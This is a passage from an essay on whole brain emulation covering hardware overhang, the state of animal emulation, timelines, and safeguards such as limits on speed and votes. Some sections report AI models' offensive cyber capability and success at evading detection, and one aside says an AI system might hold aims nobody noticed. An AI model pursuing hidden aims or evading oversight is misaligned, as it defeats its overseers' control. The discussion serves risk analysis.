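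Computing came last in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When Sandberg used a different set of historical data on computers, neuroscience came last in 51%, computing in 32% and scanning in 17%. He warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses, so the percentages are weak evidence about which technology will come last. The model is more useful for showing what would follow if each technology came last.

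| Last to arrive | Warning beforehand | People available to emulate | Emulations that $1 million could run at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Long, as smaller animal brains run first | Possibly many | 0.001 to 1 |
| Neuroscience | Possibly very little | Possibly many, if scans already exist | Often up to 1,000, sometimes billions |
| Scanning | Some, if models of small brains already work | Few | Often up to 1,000, sometimes billions |

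If computing is the last technology to be ready, researchers can emulate a mouse brain years before they have enough computing power to emulate a human one, and everybody can see human emulation coming. If neuroscience is last, Sandberg thinks the breakthrough could come when most people have stopped paying attention because the field seems to have made no progress for a long time.

Sandberg uses $1 million because an emulation starts to compete with human workers at about that price. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the top quarter of results reached several billion emulations for that money, and the top tenth reached 10¹⁶, which is more than a million for every person alive. Those results require the brain to be unexpectedly simple and hardware to have kept improving long after it was good enough. He says it is unclear how plausible these results are. Overhangs below a factor of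 1,000 were the most common, and they would still be enough to transform an economy.

The timing of scanning affects who the first emulations are. If laboratories have scanned thousands of people by the time the first emulation works, the first population can include thousands of individuals with different characters, loyalties and skills. If the first successful scan comes after everything else is ready, the whole population may be copies of one person. This is probably why Eckersley and Sandberg consider a larger starting population safer, since a varied group would be harder for one person to control and less likely to share a dangerous flaw.

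That benefit could easily disappear. One company might own all the scans, or select only the most obedient people. With today's microscopes a scan would cost billions of dollars, so few people would pay for one before they knew it could be run. Chemically preserving brains and scanning them later would be much cheaper, but the people preserved couldn't join the first population until someone scanned their brains.

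On this reasoning, the safest order is scanning, then neuroscience, then computing. The reverse order is the most dangerous, because copies of a single scanned person could then fill the world's existing computers.

### Which case is the world nearer to in 2026?

The richest projects in Sandberg's model may already be able to afford enough computing. With their budget of $1 billion, they could rent djbinder's 20,000 chips for almost three years. But $1 million would rent the chips for only 25 hours, enough to run about 0.003 emulations for a year. That is near the bottom of the range for a world in which computing comes last.

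If someone produced a finished brain model tomorrow, its effects would be gradual at first, because all the AI chips in the world could run only about 2,000 emulations.

Nobody has such a model, though. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, says that scientists have complete wiring maps for animals such as the fruit fly, but no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. It thinks the main obstacle is now building and testing models from the data, as well as collecting it. Meanwhile, the stock of chips keeps growing because AI companies want them for other purposes.

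How close the world is to an overhang depends on how much detail an emulation must include. The table uses a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents and the 16-bit speed that djbinder assumes. Its top and bottom rows rely on Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of computing and memory.

| Detail required | H100-equivalents for one emulation | Emulations the world could run | Top speedup allowed by arithmetic |
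|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1,250 | 32,000 | about 160 |
| djbinder's model | 20,000 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Detailed electrical behavior of each cell | 77 million | None at human speed | about 0.5, using every chip |

In the top row, memory determines how many chips are needed, and those chips could do far more arithmetic than one mind at human speed requires. The first emulation could therefore be both fast and cheap, although delays between chips might keep it below 160 times human speed. In the bottom row, the world still has too few chips to emulate one person, though shortcuts like the ones djbinder counts on would reduce the number needed.

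Most experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop thought an emulation would need more detail than the top row allows. If they were right, the world is still closer to having too little hardware than too much. But it is moving toward an overhang, because the number of chips is growing much faster than knowledge of how to model a brain.

AI could make the change more abrupt. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists AI among the things that could bring emulation sooner. If AI systems solved the remaining problems in neuroscience, an enormous stock of chips would already exist to run those systems, and the companies that owned the chips could move some of them to emulations at once. Emulation would then arrive sooner than expected, but without the slow computers that are supposed to make an early arrival safer.

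### When stolen computers can hold minds

Today, someone who breaks into a company's computers might use them to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. Once emulations exist, the intruder could use those computers to run an emulated hacker. If each emulated hacker captured enough hardware for one more copy every week, a single hacker would become 1,024 in ten weeks without paying for any chips. The intruder could also kill the emulations already running there, or copy them to interrogate and put to work.

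Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think the danger depends on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processor time, but expect it to be more likely to destabilize relations between countries if processor time is easy to steal.

One scenario is called "The Attacker Always Wins". If this were true in reality, no government could rely on keeping its data centers. A government that attacked first would gain hardware and weaken an enemy, and if it waited, it might lose its own hardware. Even a peaceful government would therefore have a reason to strike, and its rivals, knowing this, would have a reason to strike sooner. Speed would make this worse, because an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human (S = 1,000) could do a month of planning in about 43 minutes, leaving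 human leaders little time to negotiate.

Tests of recent AI models suggest that attackers are gaining ground. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On individual tasks that simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged a 100% success rate, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved finding and exploiting software flaws, the rates were 100% and 85%. GPT-6 Astra also solved one longer scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before.

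The testers also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on evasion, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion matters here because a thief who wants to run an emulation on stolen chips has to stay unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, important systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. A model that clearly did would come close to the attacker in Eckersley and Sandberg's scenario, unless defenders had something equally good.

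AI that finds flaws can also help defenders. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, and developers can repair a flaw once they know about it. If AI finds most of the serious flaws before emulations exist, and developers fix them, emulations might start out on safer computers than today's.

AI could also make emulations easier to attack. A contributor to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on a science-fiction project's forum, argues that a highly competent AI could probably hack or enslave an emulation relatively easily. Emulations would then need defenses against AI as well as human criminals.

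The size of early emulations would give them some protection from theft. A thief couldn't run one at normal speed on thousands of hijacked home computers, because a message takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through glass fiber. An emulation that waited that long for every 0.1-millisecond step would run about 50 times slower than a person. The thief would have to seize a large data center and keep control of it, but the owner could cut the power after noticing that thousands of expensive chips had stopped doing their usual work. Early attackers would find it easier to sabotage an emulation than to steal the hardware to run one.

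This protection weakens as hardware improves. An emulation that fits on a few chips can be hidden in any office, and its file is quick to steal. A hardware overhang makes poor security more dangerous because there are more machines to steal and each can hold more minds.

### Open or secret software

Eckersley and Sandberg think open emulation technology would be safer if people can keep computers secure. Many groups could then run emulations soon after the first one did, so no group would have a long monopoly. Outsiders could also inspect the software for hidden ways to control the minds it runs. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, they think openness may be more dangerous. Anyone who could steal enough hardware could fill it with emulations without working out how to build one.

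They tentatively favor openness because they find some reason to think that computers can be made secure enough. The tests of GPT-6 Astra don't settle whether this is possible. The model failed to break into fully hardened targets, but many companies don't protect their computers that well, and later models will probably be better at breaking in.

Openness would also do less to spread power while hardware is scarce. If one emulation needs 20,000 chips, publishing the software helps other owners of large data centers and hardly anybody else. Publishing would help many more people after a hardware overhang had built up, but that is also when stolen hardware would be most useful to an attacker. The decision whether to publish could therefore be both most important and most difficult after an overhang.

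### Would progress on emulation speed up AI?

If emulation is safer while computers are slow, a government might want to speed up the research. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this could backfire. Its author thinks a true human emulation would be very helpful, because it could improve its own mind and perhaps stop AGI from killing everyone. But the author estimates that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way there would do harm, because AI companies would use the results to build more capable AI.

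The argument starts from the fact that some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. Researchers will therefore learn to reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent long before they can reproduce a person. These results, called partial brain emulations, include small ones such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. If neuroscientists worked out how neurons change their connections over hours and days, an AI company could try those rules in its own networks the following week. An emulation needs the same rules to learn, but it also needs a complete scan and accurate models of every type of cell, which could take decades more.

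In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) uses the term "neuromorphic AGI" for AI based loosely on the principles of the brain, and treats it as a separate route from both emulation and AI built from the ground up. Participants at a 2011 workshop gave an 85% chance that neuromorphic AGI would come before emulation. They leaned very slightly toward thinking that faster emulation research would increase the danger from AI.

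Emulation researchers might try to avoid this by working in secret, but according to the forum post, such a large project probably could not prevent leaks for so many years. They could also copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out the slow changes by which it learns. The post argues that the result might act like the person for 30 seconds but could not form new memories or concepts, so it would be about as useful as the language models we already have.

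Researchers could also use machine learning to fill in whatever they can't measure. This might produce something capable sooner, but less of it would come from the person. In the author's example, the emulation is just like a human for half a minute, then slowly drifts toward an alien way of thinking. At the 2019 workshop that Wiley describes, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports research on AI risk, raised the possibility that there might be very capable emulations that aren't quite human, and that giving up some of their humanity might give them an advantage.

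At the same workshop, Sandberg and Randal Koene, who founded Carboncopies, concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much. Someone who copies a brain needs to know how its small parts behave, but not the general principles that make it intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom had long hoped to copy a mind this way, without understanding it. A good reply in the forum post is that anyone able to copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, which AI researchers could experiment on.

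Some people want this kind of transfer. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* presents emulation as a tool for studying how the brain solves computational problems, so that people can use those solutions elsewhere. The forum post also mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding. One of its neuroscientists says the company wants to collect brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

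djbinder tried to put a number on the effect and found it tiny. The calculation starts with neuroscience's share of the credit for progress in AI. Neuroscience directly inspired the original idea of a neural network and the networks used for early image recognition. It contributed nothing important to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or to most other advances of the past decade. djbinder settles on a 3% share, which means that a year of relevant neuroscience brings AI forward by 3% of a year. Spending $100 million on emulation would add about 7% to one year's budget for that research. The gain is therefore

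0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

djbinder's low and high assumptions give 0.2 days and 4 days. The high figure allows for a sudden discovery. If each decade has a 20% chance of a breakthrough in neuroscience that brings AI forward by five years, neuroscience contributes an average of one year per decade, or 10%.

The two arguments disagree less than they seem to. djbinder estimates the effect of a modest amount of money, mostly from the record of past neuroscience. According to the forum post, few ideas have passed from brains to AI so far because neuroscience hasn't got very far. The post's warning is about a project that comes close to success, and past experience is little evidence of what such a project would do. Multiplying djbinder's result by 100 suggests that $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks, but a program that large would be several times the field's yearly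 budget and might discover things that ordinary funding never would.

djbinder's estimate is the better guide for grants of the size people now consider. AI companies are advancing quickly without copying the brain, so a partial result in neuroscience would have to be very good to change their plans. The warning deserves more weight for a crash program, especially one that studies the brain's learning rules, since brains learn from far less data than today's AI models do.

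The risk also depends on which kind of research comes first. Byrnes (2023) argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that mapping how neurons connect would make the transition to AGI safer. Even the forum post partly supports this view, because researchers can map a brain without working out how it learns. Mapping first also fits Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative preference for scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. But if work on learning is held back while chips keep getting cheaper, the hardware overhang will be larger when someone first runs an emulation.

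## How close is human emulation, and will AI come first?

At the present pace, a human emulation is probably decades away, and AI that can do the work of human researchers will very likely come first. That AI could then do most of the remaining research on emulation, so the first human emulation might follow only a year or so later.

Researchers haven't yet emulated any animal to the standard set by Zanichelli and colleagues, which requires verified wiring and connections that change as they do in a living animal. The table shows researchers' progress on the five animals that matter most to the field.

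| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What the best models do | Do they learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All | Crawl toward food | No |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished in 2025 | Hold position in a current | No |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | All, including the nerve cord | Walk, groom and feed | No |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | Imitate pieces of cortex | Not as a mouse does |
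| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Run human-sized networks with statistical wiring | No |

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Biologists published the first map of the neural connections of the worm C. elegans in 1986, after 15 years of work, and they now have about ten maps from different worms. Nobody has emulated the worm in the decades since the first map, which suggests that an emulation needs much more than a wiring map.

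The best attempt that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, a model from 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The body sends sensory signals back to the neurons, and the virtual worm wriggles toward food in a realistic zigzag. But its synapses never change, so it can't learn, whereas a real worm learns to approach smells it associates with food.

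Part of the difficulty is that worm neurons also communicate outside the connections on the map. In one experiment, researchers switched on single neurons with light and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often spread differently from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes the worm's neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. Individual worms also differ more than biologists once assumed. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

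Another group of modelers ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. The group estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Zebrafish larvae may be better for connecting wiring with activity, because they are transparent. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it responded to moving patterns, and they are now mapping the wiring of the same fish. They took only about one reading per second, which is too slow to show individual spikes. A model of the circuit that larvae use to hold their place in a current can steer a swimming robot. Larvae begin to learn about five days after fertilization, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on how the larvae's synapses change as they learn.

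### The simulated fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* described the claimed upload as a complete brain emulation connected to a virtual body. In the company's video, the virtual fly follows a taste toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats.

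The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined a published brain model with a published model of a fly's body. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from the wiring map of a female fly. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that every neuron in the model has the same settings. Each connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant that the modelers found by trial and error.

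Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensations to the brain and commands to the body. A real fly's brain sends commands through more than 1,000 neurons, but Eon Systems uses a handful that biologists have linked to particular actions, such as turning or walking forward. The team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The company says the fly's vision is mostly "decorative" for now, and that hunger, hormones, plasticity and learning are largely missing.

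Two weeks later, another team showed that a realistic walk can prove very little. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and his coauthors connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body, then trained a neural network to translate between them. The combination walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training and isn't evidence of how either animal's brain works. His coauthor Bingni Brunton said in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, "We need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work."

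The criticism applies more to Eon's video than to the brain model behind it. The fly's walk comes from trained programs, as the sphinx's does, but nobody trained the brain model to feed or groom. When modelers activate its sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the mouthparts also become active, as in a real fly. This is good evidence that wiring determines some of a fly's reflexes, but much weaker evidence that wiring would be enough to reproduce a human, because a fly is born with most of its behavior and a person learns most of theirs.

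A better map, Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, appeared in September 2026. It covers every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. The nerve cord carries commands from the brain to the muscles, so modelers can now start to replace Eon's hand-chosen links with connections mapped in a real fly. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the first comparison of male and female fly brains at the level of single synapses.

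Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most didn't cover the whole path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly could play only the track its programmer had trained it on. Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but it leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells.

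### Mice, people and the Stanford project

In mammals, researchers are still mapping small samples. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimeters, or 2% to 3% of a mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimeter and contains around 16,000 neurons. By 2025, people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them.

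The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, studies living people instead. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the results. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses "digital twin" to mean a recreation of a single brain that keeps its ability to learn. But the project's own page, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), describes a model trained on data from many people to predict how a brain will respond.

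The scanners locate activity to within about a millimeter. If a cubic millimeter holds 16,000 neurons, each reading blends the activity of thousands of cells. The team hopes that a model forced to match two kinds of recording, one precise in space and the other precise in time, will reveal finer detail than either shows alone. That may work for predicting activity, and it could be very useful to doctors. But many different wirings could produce the same readings, so the model would simulate brains in general rather than emulate a particular person. It would learn from its training data but wouldn't form memories as a person does.

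### Scanning a whole human brain

A human brain fills about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, or 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels (three-dimensional pixels) at a resolution of 10 nanometers. One of today's best electron microscopes images up to 200 million voxels a second, so it would take about 190,000 years to image a whole brain. To finish in four years, a project would need nearly 50,000 such microscopes, which would cost around $100 billion.

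Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper than electron microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells when they add water, until a block one millimeter wide is about as large as a sugar cube. A light microscope can then resolve structures that were too small for it before. The method also lets technicians label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show. This matters because synapses that look identical can have different receptors and so respond differently to the same signal.

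Expansion microscopy, at the speed demonstrated so far for detailed wiring maps, would take about 900,000 microscope-years to image a human brain, even longer than electron microscopy. Microscopes 56 times faster exist, but their resolution is still too low. If engineers could combine that speed with the necessary resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, enough microscopes to finish in one year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. The project would also need 1,000 to 2,000 people, or robots to replace them, to prepare more than a million blocks of tissue.

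Somebody then has to trace the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per finished neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, tracing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall to 12 cents per neuron to bring the total down to $10 billion. AI has already cut some kinds of tracing error tenfold or more, and further progress is plausible because people can check the results against the images. Storage is a smaller problem. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, but the best compression methods could reduce that to about 20 exabytes, which would cost about $5 billion a year to store at ordinary cloud prices.

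All of this is expensive, but a rich country could pay for it. The harder problem is knowing what to do with the scan.

### How a brain changes

A scan records a brain at one moment, so an emulation must also model how the brain changes, or it couldn't remember what happened five minutes ago. Synapses strengthen or weaken for about a second after a burst of spikes. Other changes take minutes or hours and last much longer, and connections appear and disappear over days and weeks. Biologists understand the quick changes fairly well, but the slow ones depend on long chains of chemical reactions, genes switching on and off, and the cell making new proteins.

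To work out the rules for slow changes, researchers would like to examine the same synapses in a working brain twice, a few days apart, along with the molecules inside them. But the microscopes that show this much detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can examine it only once. Microscopes that can image a living brain reach only about a millimeter deep and miss most of what happens inside a synapse. Neurons in a dish are easier to observe, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

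If modelers got the rules slightly wrong, the damage might be hard to notice at first. Fairly small changes in brain chemistry are enough for tranquilizers such as benzodiazepines to impair memory, for antidepressants to alter emotional responses and for lack of sleep to disrupt learning. An emulation with faulty rules might start out as the person who was scanned and gradually turn into someone else. The faster it ran, the less time there would be to notice. A year of drift, as the emulation experienced it, would take ten weeks at S = 5 and less than nine hours at S = 1,000.

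Laboratories can collect the missing data without watching a living brain. They can grow neurons of a known type, stimulate them, preserve them after a set time and measure what has changed. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature, and more money can't shorten that time much.

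The alternative is to simulate the molecules. One node of a supercomputer has taken about ten days to simulate ten seconds of one chain of reactions inside one of the tiny bumps on a neuron that receive signals. Learning takes hours and involves many such chains, so this approach needs far better algorithms.

Most of this work would have to be done only once. People probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which it changes, so the same rules, with some adjustment for each person's genes, should work for everyone. Most of the research money would therefore be spent on the first emulation, and the main cost of later ones would be the scan.

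### When experts expect it

*Futures with Digital Minds* asked 67 experts in early 2025 when people would create the first digital mind, meaning a computer system with subjective experience. The median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Most (89%) thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI.

These figures aren't forecasts of emulation. The respondents thought brain simulations were the systems most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected AI based on machine learning to become capable of it first. Anyone who agrees with them, and who thinks a human emulation would have experiences, must give emulation a lower chance by each date than the figures above. The survey also probably attracted people who take digital minds unusually seriously.

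Max Schons, one of Zanichelli's coauthors, has published his own estimates with Asimov Press, and he puts human emulation roughly two decades away or more. He seems to have in mind something closer to a generic human brain with fixed connections than to a particular person who goes on learning. An emulation that could pursue a plan for years, which is the kind that matters for power, would take longer.

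Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A government that spent tens of billions of dollars could bring these dates forward, though it would still have to wait for experiments on learning.

Long-range forecasts in neuroscience have a poor record. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) revisited a collection of predictions from 2014 and concluded, "We are very bad at predicting exponential technology". That is a reason to distrust confident dates, whether early or late, since faster AI could make an estimate of two decades far too pessimistic.

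### AI in late 2026

AI is advancing much faster than emulation. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks would take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours on some new, harder tasks. It has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, in the autumn of 2028 models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a full working year.

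AI agents can already work together on large mathematical projects. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

AI models are still unreliable at some ordinary work. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and found that none fully met the standard it expects of employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Some forecasters therefore expect a longer wait for AGI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion released the same month by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. That is late by the standards of current forecasts, but still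 earlier than Schons's date for a human emulation.

For emulation to come first, AI would have to stall for many years while neuroscience sped up. This could happen, but the AI needed to trace 86 billion neurons and discover the brain's learning rules would itself be a large step toward AGI.

### How soon emulation could follow AGI

AGI could design experiments, write software and trace neurons far faster than people do, but it would still have to wait for tissue to be prepared and imaged. The table gives rough minimum times for the slowest physical steps.

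| Step | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Growing neurons to study how they change | 1 to 3 months per batch |
| Scanning a mouse and testing the emulated mouse | about 2 months per attempt |
| Preserving, expanding and staining a human brain | several weeks |
| Imaging the brain | 1 year with 16,000 microscopes, or 3 months with 64,000 |

These steps take about seven months if everything works the first time and somebody has already spent around $10 billion on microscopes and laboratories. A year or more is a better guess. The scan destroys the brain, so if technicians discover afterward that they failed to label an important protein, they can't scan it again. A careful team would therefore test the method on many mice, and probably on monkeys, before scanning a person.

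Checking the result would also take time. Because the original would be dead, the team could compare the emulation only with recordings from before the scan and with what friends and family remember. A team in a hurry might skip most of these tests and finish sooner, but it would then be less certain who had been emulated.

The wait also depends on whether anybody gives emulation priority. AGI would have many other uses, and a government might prefer to spend its first $10 billion on power stations or weapons. The estimate of a year or so is best read as the shortest plausible delay for a group that badly wants an emulation.

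### Would anyone need a fast human by then?

If AGI comes first, the strongest case against worrying about emulations is that they would be too slow and expensive to matter. Suppose a person takes four hours to write a 2,000-word memo. An emulation running at S = 5 on 2026 hardware would cost $8,000 per subjective hour, or $32,000 for the memo. Leading AI models cost $10 to $30 per million tokens (short pieces of words) earlier in 2026, so a text of that length would cost 3 to 9 cents. Even if the model used a thousand times as much text on research and drafts, the memo would cost less than $100. The 20,000 chips that hold one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a model that needs 8 to 16 chips.

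Cheaper chips wouldn't close this gap, because they would make AI cheaper too. The brain evolved to run on 20 watts inside a skull, and much of it handles tasks such as balance and breathing, which are not needed for work such as writing memos. An emulation has to reproduce all of that, whereas engineers can design an AI system for the hardware it runs on and keep improving it. A smaller model that did the same thinking could make emulations far more efficient, but they would still be competing with AI that doesn't have to resemble a brain.

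This argument is convincing about wages. If AGI arrives first, Hanson's economy, in which emulations do nearly all the work, looks unlikely, and so does a world in which employers copy one brilliant lawyer a million times. The argument is less convincing as a reason to think fast human minds would never matter, because people can gain or keep power without being the cheapest workers.

People might also want emulation for themselves, whatever it costs. Someone who is dying may want it in order to survive, even if AI systems do better work. If the world's stock of chips reaches 2 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, one emulation would use 0.001% of it. Plenty of people could be rich enough to pay for that, especially if AGI made its owners much richer.

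Powerful people would have another reason to want emulation: to keep up with their own AI. If a person spent 36 seconds checking each hour of an AI system's work, the system's effective speedup would fall from 1,000 to 91, as an emulated worker's would. If the owner became an emulation at S = 50, the same check would take less than a second of clock time, and the effective speedup would rise to about 830. AI could do the checking instead, but a ruler who feared betrayal might not want to rely on one AI system to watch another. Once AI had made emulation available, it could therefore be worth most to the few people who already control a great deal of AI.

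A halt to AI development could also let emulation come first. If governments stopped AI short of AGI but allowed brain research to continue, emulation might become the main route to minds that think faster than people. But the halt would have to last until emulation was ready. If that took another 20 years and the halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting long enough, or 12% if the yearly risk were 10%. The halt could be much shorter if it began when AI was already good enough to speed up neuroscience. However, governments worried enough to stop AI might also restrict emulation, since both depend on large stocks of chips and could give a small group a dangerous advantage.

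Most of the worry about unequal speed would still apply if the fast minds were AI systems that some people control, and the problem would arrive sooner. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would finish the four-hour memo in about a minute, a speedup of 240 on that task, and its owner wouldn't have to undergo fatal surgery to benefit. The owner could use it to prepare for every move by a court, a rival or a parliament before any of them had met. Access would be more equal in one respect, because millions of people can rent AI for a few dollars while hardly anyone could afford an emulation. The dangerous gap would then be between those who rent ordinary models and those who own the largest stocks of chips or keep better models to themselves. An AI system's loyalty would also be less certain, because it might have aims that nobody had noticed, whereas an emulated adviser has human motives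 that other people know from experience. The owner would gain much the same power as a fast emulation could have provided if the AI did what the owner wanted, but otherwise it's possible that no human would hold that power.

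## What could limit the risk, and could fast emulations reduce other risks?

Nobody has emulated a person yet, so governments still have time to agree on rules. Researchers and forum writers have suggested choosing carefully who is emulated first, restricting copies' votes, limiting how fast emulations run, giving everyone access to emulation, and giving emulations legal rights. None of these will work for long unless outsiders can detect violations and countries that follow the rules can keep up with those that don't.

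### Choosing the first people

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, looked at how people have chosen astronauts, judges and the first DNA donors to find a method for choosing whom to upload. Their candidates would be volunteers aged 21 to 65 who care about other people's welfare and have little interest in power. They would exclude violent criminals and people with brain injuries or certain psychiatric diagnoses. They would also exclude the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressured to volunteer.

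Applicants would answer a widely advertised call and then take a long, deliberately tedious set of tests. The finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the project allowed, so that the researchers could see how they behaved and the finalists had time to back out. If there were no other controls, Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, in case one member went rogue.

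An ambitious applicant could fake kindness on a questionnaire, though keeping up the act for a year in a shared house would be harder. But no test of a biological human can show how that person would behave after centuries of subjective time with power over everyone else. The forum post *3. Uploading* warns that even a very moral person might turn into a micromanaging autocrat.

Scanning also kills the volunteer, which narrows the choice of people to upload. In the comments on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue on LessWrong, one reader expects that anyone who agreed would be very unusual and possibly a dangerous fanatic. Others reply that sane people have joined expeditions with very high death rates, and that someone with a few weeks to live would lose very little.

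Feygin and colleagues also want someone passive who avoids conflict. Such a person would be less likely to seize power but easier for an owner to exploit. The method protects the public only if the people running the project want it to, since a dictator could use the same tests to find the most obedient candidate.

### Votes for copies

A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a discussion that the Future of Humanity Institute started on LessWrong, points out that giving each copy a vote would force governments to restrict copying severely. People rich enough to run copies would still want them, so the likely result is a large majority of copies who can't vote.

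*3. Uploading* proposes one vote for each original biological person. Someone who uploads keeps their vote, and any later copies share it. Nobody can gain votes by copying themselves, and officials can check the total against birth records. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might also limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if they deserve as much moral concern as anyone else, because otherwise people would have a reason to make more such copies.

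Sharing one vote would become unfair as the copies diverged. After a calendar year at S = 1,000, two copies would each have a thousand years of separate experience and might agree on nothing, but would still have to split one vote. A mind that engineers assembled from several brains would have no original and so no vote.

A more serious weakness is that the rule does nothing about speed. An emulation at S = 1,000 would have only one vote, but it would have 82 subjective years to plan during a 30-day election campaign.

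### Limits on speed and computing power

The most direct safeguard is to forbid emulations from running much faster than people. *3. Uploading* would either ban fast running and copying or attach conditions to them. An emulation that wanted to run fast might have to give up its mental privacy, accept changes that made it care more about others, or be supervised by a superintelligent AI. Its author thinks the police and courts would themselves need an AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest emulation. That AI would have to be trustworthy, so its designers would first have to solve the central problem of AI safety. The author accepts this and concludes that safe AI is the solution to the dangers of uploading, rather than uploading being the solution to the dangers of AI.

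Inspectors would need to see what a computer was running to know how fast an emulation was thinking. Bostrom and Shulman say that society will have to monitor even privately owned computers, partly because somebody could imprison or murder an emulation inside one. They describe a digital inspector that would look for crimes on private machines. Like Shulman's treaty inspectors, it would have public code and keep no lasting memory of the visit. They add that encryption might make some things easier to hide.

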